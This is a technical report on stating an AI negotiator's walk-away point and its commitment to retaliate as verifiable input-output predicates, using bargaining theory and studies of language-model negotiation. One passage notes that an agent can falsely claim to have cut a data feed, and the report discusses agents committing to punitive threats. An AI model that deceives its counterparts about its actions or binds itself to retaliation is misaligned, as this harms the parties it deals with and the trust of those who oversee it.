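# Stating an AI Negotiator's Reservation Value and Resolve as Input-Output Predicates

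## Background: walk-away points, resolve and exact statements about a model

An AI negotiator is a software agent that makes, accepts and refuses offers on someone's behalf. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Like human negotiators, two such agents can end up in a damaging dispute because each knows at what point it would walk away, or how hard it would retaliate, but has no good reason to believe what the other says about this. Software agents might have a solution that people lack, because one side could in principle prove a fact about its own program. But someone must first state that fact exactly, and the everyday words for it are too imprecise for a proof.

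### Outside options and reservation values

A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks end without agreement. The party's reservation value is the worst deal it values as much as its outside option.

Suppose a seller agent has a firm offer of 600 for an item and is negotiating with a second buyer, who would pay up to 900. The seller's outside option is 600, and if the two sales differ only in price, its reservation value is also 600. If selling to the second buyer cost the seller an extra 20 in shipping, the outside option would still be 600 but the reservation value would be 620. The rest of the example ignores shipping, so any price between 600 and 900 leaves both parties better off than if they made no deal.

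Negotiation scholars call that range the zone of possible agreement, and they call a party's best outside option its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Sebenius explains in *BATNAs in negotiation* that the attractiveness of each side's BATNA determines whether the zone exists and where it lies. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) writes the zone as [s, b], where s and b are the seller's and the buyer's reservation prices, and measures how the two divide the surplus b − s. At a price of 650, the seller in the example gets 50 of the 300 available, or one sixth.

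Standard definitions tend to mix a fact about value with a fact about behaviour. The glossary of the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School describes the *reservation point* as a point of indifference between taking a deal and pursuing the BATNA, which is a fact about value. Elsewhere the Program defines the reservation value as the lowest-valued deal one is "willing to accept", which sounds more like a fact about behaviour. The two numbers coincide for a well-advised person, but they may differ for a software agent. The seller might refuse 650 because it was instructed to hold out for 700, or take 560 after a long and persuasive message. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* treats a sale of the second kind as an irrational outcome with negative utility, which presupposes that it can happen. This report therefore calls the worst deal that an agent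 in fact accepts its acceptance threshold, and uses "reservation value" only for value.

### When the outside option is a fight

In some disputes the alternative to a deal is war, a lawsuit or mutual sabotage. A party's walk-away point then depends on its resolve, its willingness to endure conflict rather than concede. NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, describes resolve as the ability to stand firm while others back down, and stresses that nobody can observe it directly. Kertzer traces it to an interaction between the situation's stakes and the actor's traits. In an abstract for a talk at UC Santa Barbara, he adds that some actors are more sensitive to the costs of fighting and others to the costs of backing down.

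The standard account of why rational parties fight at all comes from the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the observation that fighting destroys something, so that a settlement with the same result and no fight would leave both sides better off. Let A and B dispute an issue whose possible settlements x run from 0 (best for B) to 1 (best for A). A would win a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If neither side likes or dislikes risk, both prefer a peaceful settlement x to war whenever

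p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

The interval has width c_A + c_B, so it is non-empty whenever either side's cost of fighting is positive. Fearon illustrates this with two people who must either agree on how to divide $100 or each pay $20 for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each person, so each has a reservation value of $30. Every split from ($31, $69) to ($69, $31) is better for both than fighting.

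In this model, military power affects p, and resolve affects the cost terms. Fearon measures costs relative to what a side would gain by winning, so a party that cares more about the issue has a lower c even if the physical damage is the same.

One of Fearon's two main explanations for why rational parties miss the interval is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose, using numbers that are not Fearon's, that A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of the $100. Fighting costs A 20, as before, but costs B either 20 or 5, and only B knows which. A soft B, whose cost is 20, values the fight at 30 and will concede up to 70. A tough B, whose cost is 5, values it at 45 and will concede only up to 55. If A demands 55, it gets 55 for certain. If A demands 70, it gets 70 from a soft B and a fight worth 30 with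 a tough one. Demanding 70 has the higher expected value whenever A thinks the probability that B is soft is above 0.625. At 0.8, A expects 62 from demanding 70, so it makes that demand. If B is tough, they then fight, even though both would have accepted any share for A between 30 and 55.

A should ignore B's announcement of which kind it is, because a soft B gains by calling itself tough. Fearon proves a general version of this: if announcements do not themselves affect either side's payoffs, then in any equilibrium where A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces. His historical case is the July crisis of 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders already expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier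 the German secretary of state, Jagow, had cabled that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." A signal carries information only if a less resolved party might hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops meets that test, but it does so by creating a real risk of the war that both sides want to avoid.

### What one proven fact could change

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applies Fearon's argument to advanced AI systems. If each side learns how willing the other is to fight, they can reach peaceful outcomes that uncertainty had ruled out. AI systems may be able to show this willingness in ways that states cannot, such as letting a counterpart inspect a copy. In the $100 example, a tough B would have to prove only that the fight is worth 45 to it. A would then demand 55 and there would be no fight. B would not have to reveal its plans or anything else about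 its aims. This matters because, as Clifton notes, agents often have reason to disclose only part of their private information when disclosing all of it would expose a weakness. Once tough parties can prove that they are tough, others can infer that a party that proves nothing is probably soft.

In the simple game above, B gains nothing from its own proof, because it gets 45 whether it fights or concedes and A keeps the whole saving. B gains only if it has some say over the split, so its incentive to prove depends on the bargaining rules. Clifton also warns that a modest gain in credibility could make conflict worse, for instance by encouraging parties to commit to threats more often.

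*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured how much language-model agents lose to private information in simulated supply-chain bargaining. The buyers and sellers closed 98 to 99 per cent of their deals, but they took about three rounds, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a Bayesian benchmark (a calculation of how fully rational agents would bargain). They realised about 95 per cent of the possible surplus before delay was counted and about 66 per cent after, compared with 93 to 100 per cent for the benchmark. Most of the loss therefore came from delay rather than failed deals. Neither side could attack the other in this trading game, so it is weak evidence about disputes where the outside option is a fight.

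Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that would suit both sides fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose agents A and B have an agreement and share a data feed. B would gain 30 by breaking the agreement. A threatens to cut the feed if B does so, in which case B would lose 100 and A would lose 40. If A is certain to carry out the threat, a breach leaves B with 30 − 100 = −70, so B keeps its word. After a breach, however, A would lose 40 by cutting the feed and repair nothing. If A weighs only the consequences from then on, it will leave the feed running, and B can work this out in advance.

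The threat can work even if B is not sure that A would carry it out. If B thinks A would cut the feed with probability q, a breach is worth 30 − 100q to B, which is negative when q exceeds 0.3. A would like to show a retaliation commitment, which is a fixed policy of imposing a stated loss if a stated trigger occurs. Such a commitment differs slightly from resolve, which would lead A to cut the feed because it considers doing so worth losing 40. A committed A follows the policy whatever it thinks of that loss when the time comes.

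### The four parts of a language-model negotiator

Anything the seller or agent A might prove must be a fact about a particular system, which has four parts.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often many billions of them. They normally stay the same from one negotiation to the next.

The context is all the input the model receives before it acts: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the history of the talks, the current offer, and the results of any tools the agent has used. The seller's figure of 600 would normally be in the context. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment on honesty among bargaining agents, drew new reservation prices for every trial, so the same weights were used with many different walk-away points.

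Given a context, the weights fix a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network computes a score z for each token, and the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities, giving token i the probability exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k). A sampling step picks one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again until the reply is complete. If only "Accept" and "Reject" have a real chance of being the first token, with scores of 2 and 0, then "Accept" has probability e² / (e² + 1), about 0.88. A model given the same offer in the same words a hundred times will therefore reject it about twelve times. An operator can remove this source of variation by setting the software to always pick the most likely token.

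The scaffolding is the software around the model that assembles the prompt, stores memory, runs tools, retries failed calls, filters replies and asks a human for approval. A one-line filter that blocks any sale below 600 would give the seller agent a price floor even if nothing in its weights produced one. More generally, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that developers rarely run neural networks as stand-alone programs and usually embed them in larger systems, which may have their own specifications.

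### Input-output predicates

The standard claim in neural network verification is an input-output predicate, a true-or-false statement that for every input x in a region X, property P holds of the output f(x). Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this form, defining a specification as one predicate over inputs and one over outputs. It defines a verifier as a tool that either certifies the claim or returns false with a counterexample, an input x in X whose output lacks P.

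Such a claim is much weaker than "the network works correctly". Albarghouthi regards a proof of full correctness as unrealistic for most networks, because nobody can mathematically define, for example, a correct translation from English into Hindi. Nobody can define good bargaining that way either, but single properties of a bargainer, such as never selling below 600, are far easier to write down.

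The usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the oldest benchmark in the field. From five measurements of distance, angle and speed, the network computes a score for each of five advisories: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or "clear of conflict", which means do nothing. The advisory with the lowest score wins. The engineers who designed the software wrote down properties that it ought to have. According to one of these, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Another, which Albarghouthi spells out, concerns an intruder that is far away and slow:

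- for every input with a distance of at least 55,947 feet, an own speed of at least 1,145 and an intruder speed of at most 60 (in the benchmark's units),
- the score of "clear of conflict" is below 1,500.

The second property doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will fly straight on. A score below 1,500 need not be the lowest of the five, so the network could satisfy the property and still select a sharp turn to avoid an aircraft ten miles away. The property also puts no constraint on inputs outside the stated ranges. A proof would establish only the property as written, and readers would have to notice these gaps themselves. The example supports Albarghouthi's view that specification is harder than verification.

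Predicates differ in how many inputs they cover. A local property concerns a small region around one known input. For example, a network is locally robust around a photograph it labels "dog" if it gives the same label to every image whose pixels differ only slightly from that photograph's. A global property covers the entire input domain. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, report that verification work deals almost exclusively with local properties, which give no guarantee for inputs unlike the known ones. The ACAS Xu properties fall between the two because they cover wide ranges of flight situations but not all of them. For the seller, a local claim might fix one transcript and vary only the buyer's last offer, from 500 to 599. A global claim would cover every transcript the model can read.

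Claims about a model also differ in how many inputs are needed to show a violation. "The seller never accepts less than 600" is a claim about single inputs, however wide the region, because one acceptance at 590 refutes it. Other claims compare the outputs for two or more inputs, and computer scientists call these hyperproperties. The simplest is monotonicity. Albarghouthi gives the example of a model that predicts house prices, which should not lower its estimate when the floor area goes up. In bargaining, monotonicity would mean that if two contexts differ only in that the second contains a higher offer, and the agent accepts in the first, then it accepts in the second. Accepting 650 and refusing 700 in such a pair of contexts would violate this, though neither response is a violation on its own.

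Boetius and Leue show that a comparison of this kind can easily be too strict. If any two nearby inputs in the whole input domain must receive the same classification, the network has to give every input the same answer, because small steps connect every input to every other. But any agent with a walk-away point must reverse its decision between two nearby prices, for example by refusing 599 and accepting 600. A stability requirement therefore has to exempt the price, or at least prices near the threshold, though it can still cover changes that ought not to matter, such as the buyer's choice of greeting.

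### Why text needs an oracle

An advisory from ACAS Xu needs no interpretation because it is the lowest of five numbers. A language model produces text, and no part of that text is labelled "acceptance". If the buyer offers 590 and the agent replies "That works, provided you cover the shipping", a lawyer would probably call the reply a counter-offer, but a program that searches for the words "that works" would record a sale below the floor.

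So the predicate also needs an oracle, a fixed procedure that decides whether a text counts as accepting, rejecting or retaliating. With an oracle O, the seller's claim becomes "for every context x in X, O does not classify the reply to x as an acceptance". (The claim must also specify whether "the reply" means the most likely reply or every reply that sampling could produce.) A different oracle yields a different claim, which may be false even if the first was true. Cordeiro and colleagues call the general problem an embedding gap. Developers need one function to turn real-world objects into numbers for the network and another to turn the network's numbers back into something meaningful, and a theorem about the network alone covers neither. The second function is trivial for ACAS Xu, but much of the meaning of a claim about free text depends on it.

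The practical remedy is to restrict the format until the oracle's task is mechanical. In *Used Car Salesbots?* each agent submits a number and a free-form message in every round. A deal occurs when the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, and the price is the midpoint of the two, so a bid of 750 against an ask of 700 gives a sale at 725. The messages may influence later numbers, but they cannot close a deal by themselves. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) instructs the seller to accept or reject a proposed price, so the oracle does little more than read one word.

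For agent A and the data feed, the natural oracle checks whether A issued the command that revokes B's access. It ignores A's prose, because A can falsely claim to have cut the feed or cut it without saying so. Where no such command exists, for example because A would retaliate with a damaging public statement, the oracle may have to be a second language model that judges the text. That model's weights, prompt and sampling settings then also become part of the predicate, and B has to examine two networks instead of one.

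## Writing a walk-away point as a predicate

The seller agent from the last section has a firm offer of 600 for an item and is negotiating with a second buyer who would pay up to 900. The condition "the seller never accepts less than 600" covers only about half of what that buyer needs to know to verify the seller's walk-away point. The rest requires several more conditions, some of which are harder to check.

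### The floor predicate

Let C be the context region, and for each context c in C let x(c) be the price of the offer on the table. The oracle O reads the agent's reply to c and classifies it as an acceptance, a rejection or neither. Suppose for now that the software always picks the most likely token, so that each context has exactly one reply. The floor predicate at r is then:

- for every context c in C with x(c) < r, O does not classify the reply to c as an acceptance.

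Economists call this condition individual rationality. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* defines it as the seller rejecting every price below its reservation price and the buyer rejecting every price above its own. The paper's utility function assigns minus infinity to a violation, so no number of good deals can offset a violation.

The floor predicate gives only a lower bound on the acceptance threshold. If it holds at 600, it also holds at 550, and a seller that accepts nothing below 700 satisfies it at 600. An agent that answers every offer with "Reject" satisfies it for every r. This is probably very easy to prove, but nobody could trade with such an agent.

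The same gap appears when the outside option is a fight. In the $100 dispute from the last section, a tough B values the fight at 45 and wants A to know it will fight any demand above 55. A floor at 45 shows this. But A will lower its demand from 70 to 55 only if it expects B to take the remaining 45, and the floor doesn't establish that B will. An agent that fights every demand has the same floor, and A gains nothing by demanding less from it.

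### The acceptance predicate and final offers

So A, or the buyer, needs to know that a good enough offer will succeed. The acceptance predicate at r is:

- for every context c in C in which the offer is final and x(c) ≥ r, O classifies the reply to c as an acceptance.

(At exactly r the agent is indifferent, and the definition settles the tie in favour of a deal.)

Without the word "final", the predicate would be false for most competent negotiators, because refusing a good offer halfway through the talks may just be haggling. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports a tournament in which OpenAI's o3 did best as a seller. On average, it opened at 3.04 times its reservation price and then gave up about 55 per cent of its remaining margin per round. A seller with a reservation price of 600 that followed this pattern would ask for 1,824, then about 1,151,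 then about 848, and would turn down many offers above 600 along the way. Yet o3 closed 95.6 per cent of the sales in which some price suited both sides, more than any other seller.

An offer is final if, under the rules of the talks, rejecting it ends them without a deal. A round limit can make an offer final, as the ten-round limit did in that tournament. The buyer calling an offer final isn't enough, since people say this when they are bluffing. The agent must also be able to tell from its context that the offer is final. If the software counts the rounds but never shows the model the count, refusing 700 in the last round is an understandable mistake.

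But restricting the predicate to final offers creates a loophole. In the same tournament, either side could end the talks at any time with a quit command. An agent that always quit in the third round would never receive a final offer, so it would satisfy the acceptance predicate without making a deal. The definition should count quitting while an offer of at least r is open as rejecting a final offer.

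The floor and acceptance predicates need not use the same number. A seller might prove a floor at 600 and acceptance from 620 upwards, without specifying how it responds to offers in between. It could not prove a floor at 620 and acceptance from 600, because it would have to both reject and accept a final offer of 610.

Some evaluations of negotiating agents already test the two sides separately. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each agent a reservation value as a hard limit and run it against a simulated counterpart whose own limit the evaluator knows. A mutually beneficial price exists in some episodes but not in others, and they report how often the agent closes a deal in the first kind and how often it wrongly closes one in the second. An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the impossible deals and zero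 on the possible ones, which a single average would obscure. Their compliance measure is less useful here because it combines violations of the reservation value, which refute a floor predicate, with prices outside the permitted range and invalid actions, which don't.

### The agent's own proposals

A seller could satisfy the floor predicate and still sell at 550, by proposing 550 itself and letting the buyer accept. A further condition is therefore that any offer the agent makes in its reply to c must have a price of at least r. In the *Used Car Salesbots?* experiment, a deal occurs once the bid reaches the ask, and the price is the midpoint. The seller never accepts an offer there, so only this further condition constrains it. If its ask is at least 600, the price is also at least 600.

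Language models sometimes propose to give away a great deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models make proposals for sums from $10 to $10,000. On average, GPT-5 mini offered the other player 7.5 per cent and Llama 3.2, a very small model, offered 67.9 per cent. A larger model, Llama 3.3, offered roughly 90 per cent when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20 per cent when it was advising a human. None of these proposals left the proposer below its floor, because its outside option was zero. If the outside option had been worth 40 per cent of the pie, Llama 3.2's average proposal would have left it below its floor, with 32 per cent.

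Zhang and colleagues add a rule that neither side may take back a concession, so a seller's next ask can't exceed its last one. One context and its output are enough to check this rule, even though it compares asks from different turns, because the transcript in the context contains the earlier asks.

### Monotonicity and responsiveness

Monotonicity, which requires an agent that accepts an offer to also accept any better one, should likewise apply only to final offers. Earlier in a negotiation, a seller might reasonably accept 650 but refuse 700 if a buyer who offers 700 looks rich enough to pay 900.

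If the floor and acceptance predicates both hold at the same r, monotonicity for final offers follows automatically. If they leave a gap, monotonicity still prevents an agent from accepting 605 and refusing 615. It also makes proofs less work, because in a given context one refusal at 599 and one acceptance at 600 determine the agent's response at every whole-number price. Without monotonicity, someone would have to check each price separately. A seller can prove monotonicity to everyone before the talks begin, since the proof does not disclose the walk-away point of 600.

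Responsiveness means that the threshold moves when the outside option moves. Suppose the firm offer in the seller's prompt rises from 600 to 700. A sensible seller then refuses a final offer of 650 that it would have accepted before. This is surprisingly awkward to write down. One attempt would be:

- for every context with a final offer there is another context, identical except for the outside option, in which the agent makes the opposite decision.

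But an agent that became *more* willing to accept as its outside option improved would pass. To exclude such an agent, one could add that if an agent refuses x with one outside option, it also refuses x with a better one. A seller whose threshold never moves would satisfy this added condition, so the definition needs both parts.

One bad transcript is enough to refute the floor predicate, the acceptance predicate or the condition on the agent's own proposals, because each applies to a single context. Refuting monotonicity takes two transcripts because it compares two outputs, which makes it a hyperproperty.

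Self-composition is a standard way to reduce comparisons of this kind to ordinary properties. As Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) describe it in *A temporal logic of security*, one runs copies of the system side by side and treats them as a single larger system. Boetius and Leue apply it to neural networks by adding a small hand-built network that generates the pairs of inputs and another that checks the pairs of outputs. For the seller, one copy would receive the transcript with an offer of 650 and the other the same transcript with an offer of 700. The check would fail if only the copy offered 650 accepted.

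The first part of responsiveness is harder because it mixes "for every" with "there is". *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) studies conditions of this form, in which for any k executions there must exist l further ones that stand in a required relation to them. No pair of transcripts can refute such a condition, because refuting it means examining every outside option and showing that none changes the agent's decision.

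Letting r depend on the context avoids this problem. Let r(c) be the outside option stated in c, adjusted for costs such as shipping, and replace r with r(c) in the floor and acceptance predicates. If C includes prompts with firm offers of 600, 700 and 800, an agent that satisfies both predicates must move its threshold by the right amount, and any failure shows up in a single transcript. But someone has to write the rule that turns a context into r(c), which is easy if the prompt has a field for the outside option and hard if the agent must work it out from a folder of emails.

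### Side payments, bundles and vague assent

So far an offer has been a single number, but real offers often include other terms. In the bargaining software of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the command for making an offer has a separate field for a side offer, and the instructions encourage agents to explore bonuses and bundles, but the utility formula counts only the price. If a test for a floor of 600 also checks only the price, a seller that sells at 620 and includes delivery that costs it 50 passes, even though it is left with 570. A seller that accepts 580 plus a separate payment of 50 fails, even though it ends up with 630.

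One remedy is to replace the price x(c) with v(d), the value of the complete deal d to the agent. The predicate then includes a valuation formula, and the other side has to believe that the formula is right. A cruder remedy is to remove the side-offer field, so that a deal can contain only a price. This simplifies the proof, but both sides lose whatever they could have gained from the other terms.

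A threshold is harder to check when offers bundle several terms, even if everyone is honest about the terms. Suppose the seller can have 620 today or 650 in sixty days. Its threshold is now a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable combinations of price and date, and monotonicity applies only where one deal is at least as good as the other in every respect. An agent that accepts 620 today and refuses 610 in sixty days is clearly consistent, because the second offer is worse on both price and date. If it refuses 650 in sixty days, we can't tell whether that is a mistake without knowing how much the seller loses by waiting.

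The predicate must also define what counts as a yes. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* points out that a price mentioned in free conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) add that people can interpret the same offer very differently depending on how it is framed. Suppose the seller has a floor of 600 and writes, "I could see us ending up around 590." An oracle that counts only the formal acceptance command will ignore this message and record no violation. But if a court later treats the message as a promise, the seller will have sold below its floor despite the proof.

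A cautious designer would use two oracles with opposite biases. The oracle for the floor predicate should count any reply that could pass for assent as an acceptance, while the oracle for the acceptance predicate should count only an unmistakable acceptance. Their mistakes then make the predicates harder to prove without making a proof misleading.

The predicate also depends on reading the offer correctly. If the buyer writes "600, less the usual 10 per cent" and the software records x(c) = 600, the floor predicate permits an acceptance at 540. A typed price field in a stated currency removes most such errors, provided the free text can't change the terms.

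Unreadable replies also need a rule. Araujo and Uhlig discarded replies in which the amount to keep and the amount to give away did not add up to the total. That is reasonable for estimating an average, but it would be wrong for testing whether an agent *ever* breaks its floor, since a discarded reply might be the violation.

### Whether language models have a threshold

This assumes that the agent's answer changes from no to yes at some point as the price rises. The quickest way to look for that point is to ask the model. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) does this in an ultimatum game over $100, prompting the responder for the minimum amount it would accept. But the answer is a single output in a single context. A model that answers "$30" has not yet responded to an offer of $25 or $35, and it might accept the first and refuse the second.

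Other studies infer the threshold from choices, and the ultimatum game suits this well because every offer is final. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) defines a switching point as the lowest offer the model accepts more than half the time. The study tested Google's Gemma-7B with sums from 2 to 10, whole-number offers and 100 repetitions of each set-up. The model's switching point was close to 1, so it accepted practically any positive offer. When the prompt gave the players names and genders, the switching point was about 1.52 for male responders and 1.46 for female ones.

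A switching point is a much weaker fact than a floor. An agent that accepts an offer of 3 in 45 per cent of cases and an offer of 4 in 55 per cent has a switching point of 4, even though it often accepts 3. (A later section discusses what should replace "never" for an agent that answers at random.) The measure also assumes that an agent is never less likely to accept a higher offer than a lower one. An agent that accepted 1 and refused everything from 2 to 5 would have a switching point of 1.

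It is also unsafe to infer a preference from the switching point. Corazzini and colleagues use it to estimate α, the weight a responder puts on getting less than the other player. In the standard formula they use, a share x is worth x − α(y − x) when the other player gets a larger share y. They report α ≈ 0.454 for Gemma. With that α, an offer of 1 out of 10 would be worth 1 − 0.454 × 8, or about −2.6, so Gemma should refuse it. This is hard to reconcile with a responder that accepts any positive offer.

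### The SILICA study

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) reports the most direct test of responsiveness so far. It introduces SILICA, a set of five classic economic and social games for testing whether groups of language-model agents behave like people. Twelve open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) played the games.

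In SILICA's ultimatum game, two players divide 100 points. In the usual version, the responder gets nothing if it rejects an offer, so it gains by accepting any offer. In a modified version, it gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should refuse anything below 40. People typically refuse offers below about a third, even when this leaves them with nothing. A model that had only learned this habit from its training text would still choose sensibly for most offers in the modified game, because the habit and the incentive both favor rejecting offers below 30 and accepting offers above 40. Only offers between 30 and 40 can show which of the two a model is following.

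At first the same model played both roles, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of nine offers, 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50, with twenty games for each offer in each version. The results differ widely from model to model:

| Model | Threshold when rejection pays 40 instead of 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill | Where the incentive puts it: rejects 10 to 37, accepts 40 and above |
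| Qwen3-14B | Rises from 25 to 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rises from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Falls from 33 to 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Falls from 50 to 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | No threshold before, now 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | None: accepts every offer in both versions |
| Phi-3, Llama-3.1 | None: rejections too few and too unsystematic |
| Gemma-2, Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen3-4B (by elimination) | Does not move |

R1-Distill, the only model in the group trained specially in step-by-step reasoning, rejected the offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games. Qwen3-8B took 10 points when it could have had 40 for certain. Qwen3-32B showed a threshold only when the payoffs changed, and that threshold was near the human value, so the model gave up 7 points whenever it accepted 33 and 3 whenever it accepted 37. Bin Tareaf counts a threshold as a sign of real preferences only if it moves with the payoffs, and finds just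 one such model among the twelve.

The count is slightly debatable because it puts Qwen2.5-7B among the models that moved only part of the way. The description of Qwen3-32B implies that a model's threshold is the highest offer it rejects, and a model loses nothing by rejecting 40 when rejection also yields 40. On the thresholds alone, if R1-Distill counts as a success, so should Qwen2.5-7B, though its choices may have been noisier.

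The study also shows that an agent can score well on a careless measure by refusing everything. Bin Tareaf computes the share of decisions that fit the modified payoffs, and the median model scores 0.61. Six of the nine offers are below 40, so a model that rejected every offer would score at least 6/9, or 0.67. If rejecting 40 also counted as correct, it would score 0.78 and pass the study's cut-off of 0.70 for following the payoffs. In the usual version of the game, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2 did reject essentially every offer, although accepting always paid. Bin Tareaf recognises the problem and relies on the thresholds instead of the score. In the terms used here, a model that rejects everything passes the floor predicate and fails the acceptance predicate, while Qwen3-8B does the opposite. A single rejection rate can't show which of the two conditions a model has broken.

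The experiment gives good reason not to assume that a model has a threshold, but it doesn't show how the best current models behave. The largest model tested has 32 billion parameters and the rest are much smaller, because all of them had to run on one consumer graphics card. The Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode was off throughout, and the finding about reasoning rests on a single model trained on a larger one's output. The experiment also compares only two outside options. Bin Tareaf worked alone, no independent analyst reviewed the code, and at least one figure is inconsistent. The paper reports that Qwen3-8B accepted the offer in all 540 games, but nine offers with twenty games each in two versions make 360.

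Larger models seem to do better, at least when they are told their limit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* tested five leading models from 2025 in 15,000 negotiations, with the reservation price in the system prompt and an instruction to check every deal against it. Where some price suited both sides, each model broke its limit in fewer than 1 per cent of negotiations. Where no such price existed, buyers broke theirs in at most 0.4 per cent, and sellers in between 0 per cent (o3) and 2.3 per cent (GPT-4.1). The limits varied from item to item, so the models' walk-away points must have changed with the prompt. This task is simpler than SILICA's, where the model had to work out from the payoffs what its limit should be.

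The averages obscure how often some models sold below their limits against a strong buyer. When o3 was the buyer and no price would have benefited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 23 of 200 negotiations (11.5 per cent), and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 9.5 per cent. A floor predicate is false for both models if its context region includes transcripts like these, however well they do against weaker buyers.

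A model's decisions can also depend on features of the prompt that have nothing to do with the deal. In SILICA's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate, Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt without changing any words or payoffs. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, from 85 per cent to about 27, and Llama-3.1's fell by 40. These two results are extreme. In the games with enough runs for a statistical test, changing only the prompt's form made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing its content did so in 56 of 111. The ultimatum game had too few runs for such a test, so it is unknown whether the same swap would shift an acceptance threshold. But a seller prompted with "accept or reject" is in a different context from one prompted with "reject or accept", and a floor proved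 for the first may not hold for the second.

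## Writing a commitment to retaliate as a predicate

Agent A shares a data feed with B and threatens to cut it if B breaks their agreement, even though A would also lose 40 by doing so. B might believe the threat because it thinks A cares enough about the agreement to accept that loss, or has a fixed policy of cutting the feed however large the loss. People call both resolve, but they need different predicates because a tolerance for losses is a quantity and a commitment to retaliate is a rule.

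### Tolerance for the costs of a fight

In the $100 dispute from the opening section, the two parties can divide the money or fight over it with even chances. Suppose A demands 70. B gets 30 if it concedes and 50 minus its costs if it fights, so a B that cares only about money will fight when fighting costs it less than 20. The predicate looks much like the seller's price floor and acceptance predicate:

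- for every context c in C in which A demands 70 and fighting would cost B less than 20, O does not classify B's reply as a concession;
- for every context c in C in which A demands 70 and fighting would cost B 20 or more, O classifies B's reply as a concession.

The 20 applies only to this demand. If A demands 55, conceding leaves B with 45, and B will fight only if that costs less than 5. For a demand d the threshold is d − 50, so a claim about B's resolve has to give a threshold for each demand. A more resolute B has higher ones. If B counted each dollar of damage as only fifty cents, it would resist a demand of 70 at any cost below 40, and a demand of 55 at any cost below 10. (Whether such numbers describe the agent or its situation is a question for a later section.)

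Some preferences push these thresholds very high. Clifton discusses spite, where harm to the other side partly makes up for an agent's own losses, and an extreme that Clifton calls unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept anything but its preferred deal. No cost makes an unforgiving agent concede, so it has no threshold. Its behavior looks like that of an agent that has committed itself to fight, even though it never made such a commitment.

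An agent with a retaliation commitment has adopted such a rule on purpose. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses the term *commitment mechanism* for a way of binding oneself to future actions that others can verify. Its example is a game of chicken, in which two cars race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver commits by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. The predicate describes the fact that the car can't swerve, but not how it got that way.

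The context region must include a range of losses from retaliating, to separate a commitment from a high tolerance for loss. If A cuts the feed when it would lose 40 by doing so, but not when it would lose 60, A has a threshold somewhere between the two. A commitment should hold at both, and a careful statement of it will include the highest loss it covers.

### What the conditional needs

The simplest retaliators are short programs. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered ten of them alongside language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It punishes each defection with one defection in the next round and never defects unprovoked. Grim Trigger also waits for a defection, but then defects for the rest of the match.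 Anyone can check these policies by reading a few lines of code. (A later section takes up programs that read each other's code before they act.)

A language model has no such lines to read, so the policy has to become a claim about its outputs. Suppose the agreement forbids B to resell the data, and A's software shows A a log of sales from a monitoring tool. "A retaliates within k replies" seems to concern several outputs at once, but the transcript records what A has done so far, so the claim reduces to single contexts:

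- for every context c in C in which the log shows a resale by B and A has since sent k − 1 replies without revoking B's access, O classifies the reply to c as revoking it;
- for every context c in C in which the log shows no resale by B, O does not classify the reply to c as revoking B's access.

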